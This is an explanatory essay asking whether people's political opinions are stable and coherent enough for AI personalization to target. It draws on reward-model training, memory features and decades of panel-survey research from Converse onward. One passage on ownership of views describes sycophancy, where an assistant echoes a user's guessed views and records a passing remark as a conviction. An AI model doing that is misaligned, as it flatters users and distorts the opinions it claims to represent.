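# Do ordinary people hold coherent enough political views to serve as alignment targets?

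## What aligning a model to a person's political views requires

Suppose a user named Dana told an AI assistant last spring that she opposes a carbon tax, a charge on fuels according to the carbon dioxide they release. Now she asks it whether a proposed subsidy for home heating is a good idea. The assistant could just explain the proposal. It could also try to base its answer on her earlier remark, but she didn't say why she opposes the tax. She may welcome the subsidy if she dislikes high energy bills, but not if she dislikes government interference in energy prices. Or she may have just opened a fuel bill when she made the remark, and not thought about carbon taxes since.

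AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. An alignment target is whatever developers train or instruct a model to match, in this case one person's political views. Developers try to match them through personalization, which means changing a model's behavior to fit one user. This approach depends on whether ordinary people hold coherent political views, which political scientists have debated since Philip Converse took up the question in 1964.

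### How a user's opinions get into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then usually train it further on human ratings, a method with the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks by giving each response a score. The developers then adjust the language model until it produces responses that score highly. A common formula ties the scores to the picks:

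P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The formula predicts that raters will pick A half the time if the scores are equal, and about 73 percent of the time if A leads by one point.

Developers usually train a single reward model on the choices of all raters. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that this serves an average user who may not exist. If 60 percent of raters like direct responses and 40 percent want caveats, training favors directness for everyone. Many of Gârbacea's examples concern style, but they also include political ideology, where a compromise may satisfy neither side.

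A model can be given Dana's own opinions in three ways. The simplest is to leave the model unchanged and add text about her to its prompt. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes custom instructions, which users write themselves, from saved memories, which ChatGPT stores at the user's request or because they look useful. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats. So Dana's remark might reach the model as a sentence she supplied, a note ChatGPT made, or an old conversation it looks up. The text can also come from a questionnaire. For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built one assistant that received summaries of a user's earlier conversations and another that received a summary of an intake survey. The study was about relationship advice, but the survey version shows how much an answer can change before it is stored as a trait. A 4 out of 5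 on one scale became the phrase "often stays on task".

Developers can instead fit a reward model to Dana's own ratings, or adjust the part of a shared one that is specific to her. The difficulty is getting enough ratings. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) notes that each user supplies only a few, and that each is an uncertain observation of what the user really prefers. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) presents a way of adapting a reward model to new users, and one of its tests allowed 50 rated pairs of summaries per new user. Fifty pairs may well be enough to reveal a taste for brevity, but on politics they would have to cover taxes, policing, immigration and everything else, and each choice would mix agreement with an argument and liking for the way it reads. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language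 Models* (2026) also identifies a risk of overfitting, in which the model learns chance patterns in one person's few ratings.

The most ambitious option is a digital twin, a model that is given one real person's past answers and then answers, or even votes, as that person would. For example, a twin of Dana could vote on the heating subsidy before she had heard of it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies twins that use a citizen's past policy choices to predict their choices on new proposals. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform whose agents interview users and later state opinions in their absence.

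Developers can combine these methods. Gârbacea suggests using text about the user for the current situation and training for stable, long-term preferences. The key challenge, according to Gârbacea, is telling stable preferences from temporary ones.

### When a model needs the user's views at all

A lot of political help needs no such target. The assistant needs facts to tell Dana what the heating subsidy would cost and who would receive it, and it needs to be fair to both sides when it lays out their arguments. It can even write a letter against the subsidy on her instruction alone, without a theory of what she believes. It needs a target when it goes beyond what she has just said, for example by recommending the position that fits her, choosing which arguments to put first based on her past remarks, or acting for her.

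OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has elements of both approaches. When OpenAI presented an earlier version, it encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda", an example of informing rather than following. The company revised the Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models also need to understand human intentions and values when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the change as meaning that models should now draw on conversations and memories to understand what a person prefers.

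According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade press, the revision says a model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. The model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that goes further. The model may raise points that users might care about on reflection, but it should not "treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision" already made. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave this way. Even if they did, a model could not use the rules to determine which of Dana's remarks express a lasting view, because that depends on Dana.

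### Five conditions for a usable target

First, Dana must hold the view before anyone asks about it. She may instead form one when asked, from whatever comes to mind, such as that fuel bill. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. Or she may have no opinion and answer to be polite, which makes her answer a nonattitude. Researchers can't observe a view before asking for it, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as whether people choose a "don't know" option, give the same answer when asked again, or change their answer when the question changes trivially.

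The view also has to last. An assistant that relies in December on a remark Dana made in April assumes that Dana would still make it. Panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions months or years apart, provide the most direct evidence on this. A repeated answer does not prove that the view existed in between, since Dana could form the same opinion anew each time from the same considerations. That might be good enough for an assistant, as long as the considerations don't change.

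An assistant can infer a person's view on heating subsidies from their view on a carbon tax only if the two views are connected. Political scientists use the word "constraint" for how well a person's view on one issue predicts their view on another. They usually measure it by comparing many respondents' answers across issues. In a newer test, researchers give a model some of a person's answers and check how well it predicts the rest. Both methods can fail to detect coherence in someone whose opinions follow a logic that few others share.

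Alignment also requires elicitation, which is any procedure that gets a person to state a view, such as a survey question, a rating task or a chat. If Dana opposes a "carbon tax" but supports a "pollution fee" on identical terms, an assistant that heard only one of the two phrases has stored a reaction to the wording rather than a view of the policy. Researchers test for this by randomly varying the wording, order or format of questions, and by having the same person rate the same material twice.

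The last condition, that the view is in some sense the person's own, is the hardest to define. Dana may have taken her position from a party cue, that is, from learning where her party or its leader stands. That alone doesn't disqualify the view, because people get most of their beliefs from others. It seems more worrying if she would switch as soon as the leader did, or if the assistant supplied the view. Through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what fits their stated or guessed views, a model could turn her passing remark into a conviction and then record it as hers. Relevant evidence comes from experiments on party influence, audits of assistants, and studies of how opinions change after people receive and discuss balanced information. This evidence can't settle the question alone, because someone still has to decide whether the view Dana would reach after a weekend of discussion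 has a better claim to be hers than the one she holds today.

Four of the five conditions resemble the marks of a genuine preference that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw from survey research: it lasts, survives rewording, fits with related attitudes and predicts what people do. Ownership is added here. All five are matters of degree, and personalization methods don't depend on them equally. A stored remark mainly has to last, at least until the conversation turns to another issue. A personal reward model depends heavily on the rating task, because ratings are its only data. A digital twin needs all five, and connection most, because it is meant to answer questions nobody has asked Dana. It also acts on decisions that, according to *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), lack a ground truth, so only her own answers can show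 that the twin got her wrong.

### Views, answers and error

Those answers are imperfect evidence, and most research on the subject starts from one equation to describe the imperfection:

answer = view + error

Error here means measurement error, the part of an answer that comes from the question or the interview and not from the person's view: a misread word, a hasty click, a scale without the right option. In the basic model errors average out to zero and have no relation to the view. The variance of the answers, meaning the average squared distance from their mean, is then the variance of the views plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share that comes from the views:

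reliability = variance of the views / variance of the answers

A reliability of 1 means that all differences between people's answers reflect real differences of opinion. At 0 the answers are pure noise.

Researchers can't observe views directly, so they ask people the same questions twice and compute a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two sets of answers go together. It is 1 if people who score above the average in one round also do so in the other, in exact proportion, around 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second, and negative if high answers in one round tend to go with low answers in the other.

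In a hypothetical example, Dana and three other people rate a carbon tax from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), once in spring and once in fall.

| Person | Spring answer | Fall answer | View, if it never changed | Spring error | Fall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 5 | 3 | −2 | +2 |
| Eli | 5 | 1 | 3 | +2 | −2 |
| Farah | 5 | 5 | 7 | −2 | −2 |
| Gus | 9 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +2 |

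The mean is 5 in both rounds. To get the correlation, multiply each person's distance from the mean in spring by the same person's distance in fall. Only Gus contributes anything, 4 × 4 = 16, so the average product over four people is 4. Dividing by the variance of the answers, which is 8 in each round, gives 0.5. (When the variances differ, the divisor is the square root of their product.)

Two explanations produce exactly the same answers. In the first, the question measures views perfectly and people changed their views. Dana moved from firm opposition to the middle, and Eli moved the other way. In the second, shown in the last three columns, nobody changed. Dana and Eli held a view of 3 throughout, Farah and Gus held a view of 7, and the question added or subtracted two points at random. The views then have a variance of 4 and the answers a variance of 8, so reliability is 0.5.

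The ambiguity is general. If the views and the errors each vary as much in one round as in the other, and errors in one round have no relation to errors in the next, then

correlation of the answers = reliability × correlation of the views

When people answer the same question in two survey rounds, the correlation between their answers depends on the question's reliability multiplied by the stability of their views. A correlation of 0.5 could come from a perfectly reliable question and changing views (1 × 0.5), a noisy question and stable views (0.5 × 1), or a bit of both (about 0.71 × 0.71). Two rounds of one question aren't enough to tell these cases apart. Researchers need more rounds or more questions, together with assumptions about how views change.

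If Dana changed her mind, an assistant should discard the 1 and keep the 5. If the question was noisy, the assistant should average the two answers to get 3. With only the spring answer and a reliability of 0.5, the best simple guess is halfway between her answer and the group's mean, which is again 3. The noisier the question, the more a good guess about Dana depends on other people's answers.

The equation also doesn't account for slanted wording. A wording that raises everyone's answer by two points doesn't change the correlation, so a question can be highly reliable and still slanted. Reliability also describes a group, so a figure of 0.5 could mean that everyone answers with some noise, or that half the respondents have firm views and the other half guess. In the second case, an assistant would need to know which half Dana is in. A more awkward problem is that the model assigns everyone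 a view, defined as the average of the answers a person would give if asked afresh an unlimited number of times. Someone who has never thought about carbon taxes and picks numbers at random is therefore assigned a view in the middle of the scale.

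## Panel surveys: do people give the same answer twice?

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Philip Converse (1964) found that ordinary people's views on one issue barely predicted their views on another. One objection was that each person might combine positions by a private logic that comparisons across respondents couldn't detect. Personalization depends on something like this, since a model fitted to one person could learn that person's logic. Converse reasoned that people with such a logic would at least give the same answers from one interview to the next. He checked this with a University of Michigan Survey Research Center panel that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many respondents' answers changed. The panel's third round also made it possible to separate changed minds from noisy questions, which two rounds can't do.

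### The answers of 1956, 1958 and 1960

The panel covered eight policy issues. Interviewers read out statements, for example that the government in Washington ought to see to it that everyone who wants to work can find a job. On a typical item, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin. Overall opinion in the country had hardly changed between interviews. Smith (1981) points out in *Nonattitudes* that this makes it unlikely that large numbers of people had really changed their minds, because the changes in one direction would have had to offset those in the other almost exactly.

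Converse ranked the items by the correlation between people's answers in 1958 and 1960. School desegregation was the most stable, followed by fair treatment for Black people in jobs and housing, guaranteed employment, isolationism, federal aid to education, foreign economic aid and foreign military aid. The least stable item, which Converse labeled federal housing, was a statement that the government should leave "things like electric power and housing" to private businessmen. Smith puts the two-year correlations for policy items at 0.3 to 0.5, but the correlation for the housing item was only 0.24 between 1956 and 1958.

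Party identification, meaning whether people think of themselves as Democrats or Republicans, was far more stable than opinions on any of the policies. Converse found this ironic, because in theory a party is a means to the policies its supporters want, and people should hold on to ends more firmly than to means. His explanation was that most people think about politics in terms of visible groups. The housing item was hard to answer that way because its wording doesn't make clear whether government or business would gain. He suspected that many respondents had never thought about the issue before the interview and wouldn't again until the next one.

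Converse also wrote that 18 in 20 members of Congress would probably take the same positions after two years. He had no repeated interviews with politicians, so he inferred this from how closely their survey answers matched their votes in Congress. Smith calls the comparison between politicians and the public weak for this reason, and adds that the two groups were often asked notably different questions.

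### Fixed views and coin flips

Converse was most struck that people's answers from 1956 predicted their 1960 answers as well as their answers from 1958 did.

Answers given four years apart typically correlated as highly as answers given two years apart. Steady change of opinion would not produce this pattern. If everyone's view drifted, so that each answer depended on the previous one and on nothing earlier, the correlations would multiply. For example, if the 1956 and 1958 answers correlated at 0.4, and so did the 1958 and 1960 answers, the correlation between 1956 and 1960 would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

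Converse found only two simple explanations that fit. In one, some people deliberately switched sides at every interview, which he dismissed as nonsense. The other was his "black and white" model, in which some people hold a view that never changes and all the others answer at random. If a share p of respondents is fixed, all of them agree with their earlier answer, and so do half of the rest, by luck:

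agreement = p + (1 − p)/2

Solving for p gives p = 2 × agreement − 1. With 65 percent agreement, which is 13 in 20, p is 30 percent. Out of 100 people, 30 have a fixed view and 70 guess, and 35 of the guessers happen to land on the same side twice. The length of the interval makes no difference, because a coin flipped after four years is no more random than one flipped after two. (Converse's guess for Congress, 90 percent agreement, would mean that 80 percent of members have fixed views.)

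The model also predicts how strongly people's second and third answers should correlate. In the example, the 35 people who switch sides between the first two interviews must all be guessers, so their second answer should not help predict their third. The other 65 are 30 people with fixed views and 35 guessers who happened to repeat their answer. If both sides are equally popular, the correlation between their second and third answers should be 30/65, or about 0.46. Converse ran this test on the real data for power and housing. The model predicted correlations of 0 for the switchers and 0.47 for the others, and he found 0.004 and 0.49.

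Converse had picked that item because it seemed the most likely to fit. The question was abstract and remote from most people's lives, and little happened in those years to change the minds of those who had a view. By contrast, the crisis at Little Rock might well have changed minds about desegregation, and reports of waste might well have changed minds about foreign aid. The other items fit less well, with correlations such as 0.07 and 0.35, and Converse doubted that any would pass a formal test. He attributed the difference to a small "third force" of people who had genuinely changed their minds, and concluded that these items otherwise worked the same way. He admitted that no unequivocal mathematical test could confirm this. So the claim that most answers to policy questions are either fixed or random rests on one item, chosen as the best candidate, and on a judgment that the others are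 similar enough.

### Nonattitudes and issue publics

Converse later called the random answers nonattitudes. Smith distinguishes hidden nonattitudes, where people make up an answer to be polite or avoid looking ignorant, from "self-confessed" ones, where they admit to having no opinion. The hidden ones are the problem for an assistant, because it could store a made-up answer as the user's real opinion.

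It's less clear how little thought or belief must lie behind an answer for it to count as a nonattitude. Converse's descriptions range from no belief at all to hastily made judgments. Suppose Dana understands a question about carbon taxes, has never considered it, and gives her honest first reaction. Smith thinks her answer would apparently count as a nonattitude, even though it is sincere and might be informative. He suggests that attitudes and nonattitudes lie on a continuum, which the black and white model obscures by dividing people into two groups.

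Surveys of political knowledge provide some evidence of hidden nonattitudes. Smith cites a Gallup poll in which 96 percent of respondents had an opinion on the importance of a balanced budget, but 25 percent didn't know whether the budget was balanced and another 8 percent wrongly thought it was. In a 1956 study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, between 14 and 47 percent of those who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion. The Illinois finding is stronger evidence, because it's harder to have a view on a proposal when you can't define its terms than to care about balanced budgets without following the accounts.

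In Converse's account, someone who guessed on one issue could have firm views on another. He called the people with real opinions on an issue its issue public. None of the eight issue publics was a clear majority of the electorate, and the one for power and housing was below 20 percent. They overlapped only loosely, so a person might care about race policy and ignore foreign aid. Still, the number of people who belonged to all eight was more than five times what chance would produce, as was the number who belonged to none.

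He used the same idea to answer the complaint that the questions were bad. He searched the open-ended parts of the interviews for people who had shown concern about an issue, such as race, without prompting, and then checked their answers to the standard questions on it. Their answers were much more stable, and began to approach the stability of party identification, so the questions seemed to work for people who cared about the issue. An assistant could likewise judge what users care about by which issues they raise themselves.

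### Later panels and political elites

By the 1970s party loyalties had weakened, and Americans seemed to be forming firmer views on issues. Converse and Markus (1979), in *Plus ça change…*, checked whether this showed in a new panel that ran from 1972 to 1976. They found that the gap in stability between party and issues was nearly the same as in the 1950s. Some issues were more stable than others. Hill and Kriesi (2001), in *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, cite American correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 for questions on social welfare and 0.62 to 0.64 for moral issues, compared with 0.81 to 0.83 for party identification.

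Converse lacked panel data on elites in 1964, but he later had panels of both elites and the public in France, with some identical questions. *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) cites his book with Roy Pierce (1986) and a study by Jennings (1992) for the finding that elites' answers are much more stable than the public's on the same questions. This supports Converse, because a badly written question ought to confuse politicians too.

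This argument is incomplete, because reliability also depends on how far apart people's views are. The views of Dana, Eli, Farah and Gus had a variance of 4, which gave a reliability of 0.5. In a more divided group with a variance of 16, the same question with the same errors has a reliability of 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. Politicians could therefore look more stable partly because they disagree more.

Hill and Kriesi applied the black and white model to a Swiss survey that asked the same people four times between December 1993 and fall 1995 about six policies to cut pollution from cars. One was a CO2 tax, much like the one Dana opposes, that would have raised the price of gas by about 10 centimes a liter. Hill and Kriesi added a group to the model for people who change their minds once and keep the new view. They couldn't directly observe who belonged to which group, so they estimated each group's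 size from the patterns of answers, allowing for people whose answers were consistent by chance.

| Policy | Stay on one side | Vacillate | Change once and stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| CO2 tax | 40% | 53% | 7% |
| Large gas price increase | 44% | 48% | 8% |
| Promotion of electric vehicles | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| Car-free zones | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| Parking restrictions | 37% | 58% | 5% |

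Lasting changes of mind were rare, as Converse had thought, but more than 30 percent of respondents had fixed views on each policy. The Swiss were publicly debating these measures at the time, which may have raised that share. On the CO2 tax, vacillators had about a 57 percent chance of agreeing at any given interview and a 37 percent chance of disagreeing. Hill and Kriesi could reject equal chances of agreeing and disagreeing for five of the six policies, so even the unstable answers contained some information, at least about vacillators as a group.

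Hill and Kriesi also report that the vacillators' answers varied two to three times as much as those of people with fixed views. They see this as evidence against the idea that noisy questions cause the instability, since they find it implausible that the same question is so much noisier for some people than for others. But they had sorted people into these groups by how their answers changed, so a large difference was bound to appear.

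More recent panels seem to give conflicting results on immigration. Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020), in *The Stability of Immigration Attitudes*, used nine panels from the United States and Europe and found that views of immigration were remarkably stable through the 2008 recession, Brexit and the refugee crisis. *Stability and change in political trust* (2024), based on six panels, found trust about as stable as attitudes to immigration and redistribution. But Nepaul and Stern (2026), in *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint*, analyzed panels from the US General Social Survey and found that views of immigration were the least stable of four issues. Across the four issues, volatile influences accounted for 66 to 82 percent of the variation in answers, and most of these influences faded within a month or two.

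The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kustov and colleagues corrected for measurement error and studied people's overall view of immigration, not their views on particular policies. The volatile part in Nepaul and Stern's results includes both measurement error and real shifts in what people have in mind. A person can have a lasting general attitude and still give erratic answers to a single question about it. If so, an assistant that asked Dana several questions about immigration over several months might learn something lasting about her views, while one that saved a single remark would mostly record noise.

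### The same answers without any guessing

The pattern that led Converse to his model could also arise without anyone guessing or changing their mind. Everyone might have a lasting view on one side of the issue but express it only about 77 percent of the time, because of misreadings, moods and awkward wording. Two answers from the same person would then agree with probability 0.77² + 0.23², which is again about 65 percent, whether the interviews are two years apart or four. The table compares this explanation with the black and white model and with steady change, where everyone has a 35 percent chance of switching between one interview and the next.

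| | 30% fixed, 70% guess | Everyone has a lasting view, with noise | Steady change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side after two years | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Same side after four years | 65% | 65% | 54.5% |
| Same side in all three interviews | 47.5% | 47.5% | 42% |
| Switchers who repeat their second answer | 50% | 50% | 65% |

The panel results are clear evidence against steady change, but guessing and noise would produce identical figures. Converse's test of people who switched sides can't distinguish the two if answers have only two sides. Whenever agreement is the same over every interval, people who switch between the first and second interviews will split evenly at the third, whatever the reason. Finer answer scales or a fourth interview would help, but not by much. Over four interviews, 39 percent of people would stay on the same side under guessing and 36 percent under noise. Converse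 recognized that a range of probabilities between certainty and a coin flip could describe most of his items. He thought these intermediate cases weren't needed to explain the answers on power and housing, but they remain possible.

The difference matters a great deal for an assistant. Suppose Dana has opposed a carbon tax three times in a row. If 70 percent of people guess, the chance that she has a fixed view is about 63 percent. If everyone has a lasting view and the questions are noisy, the chance that she truly opposes the tax is about 98 percent.

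Randomness in the questions and randomness in the opinions look the same in the data, which Freeder and colleagues call an observational equivalence problem. Christopher Achen blamed the questions for unstable answers, while John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that people have conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind. To choose between these explanations, researchers need data besides repeated answers to one question, such as answers to several questions on the same topic or a separate measure of what each person knows.

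## Statistical corrections: unstable opinions or noisy questions?

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen attributed unstable survey answers to noisy questions. When he corrected for this noise statistically, most people's views looked stable. The dispute since then has mostly been about whether such corrections remove noise in the questions or noise in the opinions themselves.

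### What three interviews can reveal

Three interviews can separate noise from change with one assumption beyond equal reliability and unrelated errors. Views must change step by step, so that once you know a person's view at the second interview, the first tells you nothing more about the third. Then the correlation between the first and third answers reflects two steps of real change, but unreliability lowers it only once, as it does for answers one step apart. That is enough to solve for reliability:

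reliability = (correlation of 1st and 2nd answers × correlation of 2nd and 3rd answers) / correlation of 1st and 3rd answers

Dividing the correlation between two successive answers by the reliability then gives the correlation between the views behind them. Heise published this version in 1969. In all three hypothetical cases below, successive answers correlate at 0.4, and only the correlation between the first and last answers differs.

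| 1st and 3rd answers | Reliability | Successive views |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The first row is roughly what Converse found, and the formula attributes all its instability to noise. The last row shows steady change without noise.

But in an electorate that follows Converse's black and white model, with 30 percent of people holding fixed views and 70 percent guessing, all three correlations are 0.3 if both sides are equally popular. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.3 and perfectly stable views, even though most people have no view at all, because it counts a guesser as having a fixed view in the middle of the scale. So the correction can't show that people have made up their minds. It also counts a real opinion as error if the opinion has gone by the next interview. If Dana turned against the carbon tax for three weeks after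 reading an article, the correction would count her answer during those weeks as error.

Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied Heise's formula to 265 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was 0.92 for facts such as age and education, 0.66 for attitudes and 0.49 for beliefs about race. Questions about how often people socialize with friends, neighbors and relatives had reliabilities of about 0.60, lower than the typical attitude, presumably because people find it hard to summarize their social lives in a survey answer. Low reliability on a political question may likewise come from the difficulty of answering it rather than the lack of a stable opinion.

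The assumptions can also fail badly. For confidence in the people running the executive branch, Hout and Hastings got a reliability of 10, although the maximum is 1. The formula divides by the correlation between the first and last answers, so an estimate that high is possible only if those answers were almost unrelated. They may have been unrelated because George W. Bush was president in 2006 and Barack Obama in 2010, so respondents were judging different people.

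### Averaging many questions

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder used a simpler method in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). They averaged each person's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as economic policy, and compared the averages over time. If a misreading pushes one answer up and haste pushes another down, the errors partly cancel. Stability rose with each added question, and averages of 25 economic questions were about as stable as party identification. They concluded that most people hold stable views on broad subjects and that single questions measure those views poorly.

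A standard formula gives the gain to expect. Let r be the correlation between two answers to a single question, and k the number of questions. Averaging leaves the variance of the shared view alone and divides the variance of independent errors by k. If the view itself doesn't change, the averages should correlate at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula requires the questions to be interchangeable, meaning that each measures the same view with the same amount of independent noise. Freeder and colleagues report results from an American panel that was asked between 1972 and 1976 about higher taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, government health insurance, and economic aid to Black people and other minority groups. A single question correlated with itself over time at 0.43 on average, so four questions should give 4 × 0.43 / (1 + 3 × 0.43), or about 0.75, but the observed figure was 0.61.

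| Questions averaged | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The four questions aren't interchangeable. Someone can spend decades supporting public health insurance and opposing guaranteed jobs. Such lasting views make the answers to each question more stable, but averaging across questions shrinks them along with the noise because each view is specific to one question.

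Suppose 15 percent of the variation in each answer comes from a general view of the government's role in the economy, 28 percent from a lasting view on the particular issue and 57 percent from noise. Answers to the same question in 1972 and 1976 would then correlate at 0.15 + 0.28 = 0.43. If we average answers on four issues, the general view still contributes 15 points of variation, but the specific views contribute only 28/4 = 7 and the noise about 14. Lasting views therefore account for 22 of the 36 points, and the averages would correlate at 0.61. The same breakdown gives 0.50 for two questions and 0.56 for three, exactly as observed. Other mixtures could come close, particularly if some people's general views changed between the two years.

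This limits personalization. An assistant can use averaging to learn whether Dana leans left or right on economics, but averaging loses what is specific to her view of health insurance.

### Noise in the opinions themselves

Freeder and colleagues agree that averaging raises stability but deny that this shows where the noise came from. In their model, an answer contains a person's true attitude and three kinds of noise: ordinary measurement error, variation from the considerations that happen to be on the person's mind, and noise that affects only people who don't know where the parties or candidates stand on the issue. Averaging reduces all three. If Dana's opinion of the carbon tax depends on whether she has just opened a fuel bill, averaging reduces that variation just as it reduces the error from a misread word.

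To tell unstable opinions from noisy questions, researchers had long compared people who know a lot about politics with people who know little. If noisy questions cause the instability, both groups' answers should be about equally unstable. Achen found little difference between the groups, and the differences others found were often modest. In the 1972–76 panel, the correlation for the four-question average rose only from 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth to 0.67 in the most knowledgeable, which seems to support Achen.

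Freeder and colleagues argue that these studies should have measured whether people know which positions go with which side, which they call placement knowledge. The surveys had asked people to place themselves and the candidates or parties on the same scales. Respondents were counted as having placement knowledge on an issue if they put the more liberal candidate or party to the left of the more conservative one in both interviews. Putting both at the same point or answering "don't know" counted as a failure.

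With this measure, people who placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four economic issues had averages that correlated at 0.88 between 1972 and 1976, compared with 0.36 for people who got none right. The 0.88 is based on few people, since only 8 percent of the panel got all four right, while 35 percent got none. But the difference also appeared across six American and British comparisons with four-question scales, where the correlations averaged 0.82 for people with perfect placement knowledge and 0.34 for people with none. In some of the British data, over 40 percent of people were in the top group.

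Averaging more questions barely raised the correlation for people without placement knowledge. Freeder and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable opinions, rather than noisy questions, are mainly to blame. The result supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because averaging cancels noise around a view that the questions share. If people held four firm but unrelated views, averaging would shrink the variation from their views and from noise equally, and the correlation would not change. This is plausible, because people with little placement knowledge often took strong positions on single issues that pointed in opposite ideological directions, and so looked moderate on average.

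The comparisons on single questions avoid this problem. On all 38 issues examined, people who placed the parties or candidates correctly gave more stable answers than people who didn't, although the gap varied a lot. To check whether people who place parties correctly are simply more careful readers, Freeder and colleagues compared each respondent's answers across issues. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue when they placed the parties correctly on it than when they didn't. General carefulness can't explain this difference, because each person is being compared with themselves.

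Not everyone with placement knowledge has stable opinions. Those who agreed with their own party or candidate on an issue were much more stable than those who disagreed. The link between placement knowledge and staying on one side of an issue doubled when the comparison counted only agreement with a party the person stuck with. On most issues, people who knew their party's position and disagreed with it changed their answers a great deal. The exceptions were issues such as abortion, marijuana, women's rights and busing to desegregate schools, on which people can have a gut reaction without knowing much about policy. The instability among people who disagreed with their party is probably the best evidence against noisy questions as the main explanation. Someone who understands a question well enough to place both parties on it ought to be able to place themselves, whether or not they agree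 with their party.

From these results, Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They first counted the groups whose answers correlated at 0.70 or more, which made up 25 to 50 percent of the public, depending on the panel. They then lowered the range because only 70 to 80 percent of people with placement knowledge agree with their party on a given issue. The estimate depends on the 0.70 cutoff and comes mostly from economic questions. It also describes groups, so it can't identify which users have stable views. The British share in the mid-1990s, before any such reduction, was about 60 percent. The American figure may have risen as the parties have moved apart and more people have learned where the parties stand.

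This evidence does not establish what causes what. People may learn their party's position and adopt it, or care about an issue first and then find out which party agrees with them. They may also have no view and give the party's position when an interviewer asks. Freeder and colleagues explicitly take no side on this. Their argument requires only that placement knowledge predicts stability.

### Returning to a baseline

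Sociologists have approached the problem from a different angle, by asking whether a changed answer stays changed. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, contrast two ways in which a person might arrive at an answer:

active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

settled disposition: answer now = personal baseline + temporary influences

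If Dana actively updates, a change in her view last year carries over into this year. If she has a settled disposition, her view drifts back to its baseline. When people update, their second interview answer best predicts their third, and the first adds nothing. When they have settled baselines, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, and the best prediction is based on their average.

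Kiley and Vaisey tested this on 183 items from General Social Survey panels between 2006 and 2014. The items covered social habits and religious practice as well as political opinions. Each panel interviewed people three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 40 percent of the items. For most of the others, people's second answer predicted their third only slightly better than their first did.

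One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 would have repeated the new answer at the third interview. Instead 147 did, about 18 more than expected, or less than 1 percent of the sample. A better estimate of lasting change is 37 people, because half of those with a lasting change would have repeated the new answer by chance, but that is still under 2 percent. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, lasting change was below 1 percent of the sample on most items and never above 5 percent.

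The exceptions mostly make sense. Answers to all six questions on gay rights showed lasting change, while leading politicians were also changing their positions. Party identification also showed lasting change. On some topics, only young people's answers did. For example, people over 30 showed no lasting change in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative.

Vaisey and Kiley returned to the data with a different method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). They analyzed each panel separately, which turned the 183 items into 536 data sets. Settled dispositions fit better in 71 percent of them and active updating in 16 percent, with the rest inconclusive. Only three items favored updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. All three concern behavior, and changes in gun ownership tend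 to last because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it. The new method uses more of the information in each panel, including answers from people who changed only at the last interview. But because both studies use the same people's answers to the same questions, the second is a check on the first and not independent support for it.

A person who picks answers at random also fits the settled model, with a baseline in the middle and large temporary influences, so Kiley and Vaisey separately measured how consistently people answered. Views on abortion were both settled and consistent, particularly when several questions were combined. Views on how much the government should spend on various programs were much less consistent. Neither study can distinguish a temporary change of opinion from a mistake in answering. They provide good evidence that Dana's answers move around some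 central point, but much less evidence about whether she has thought about that point.

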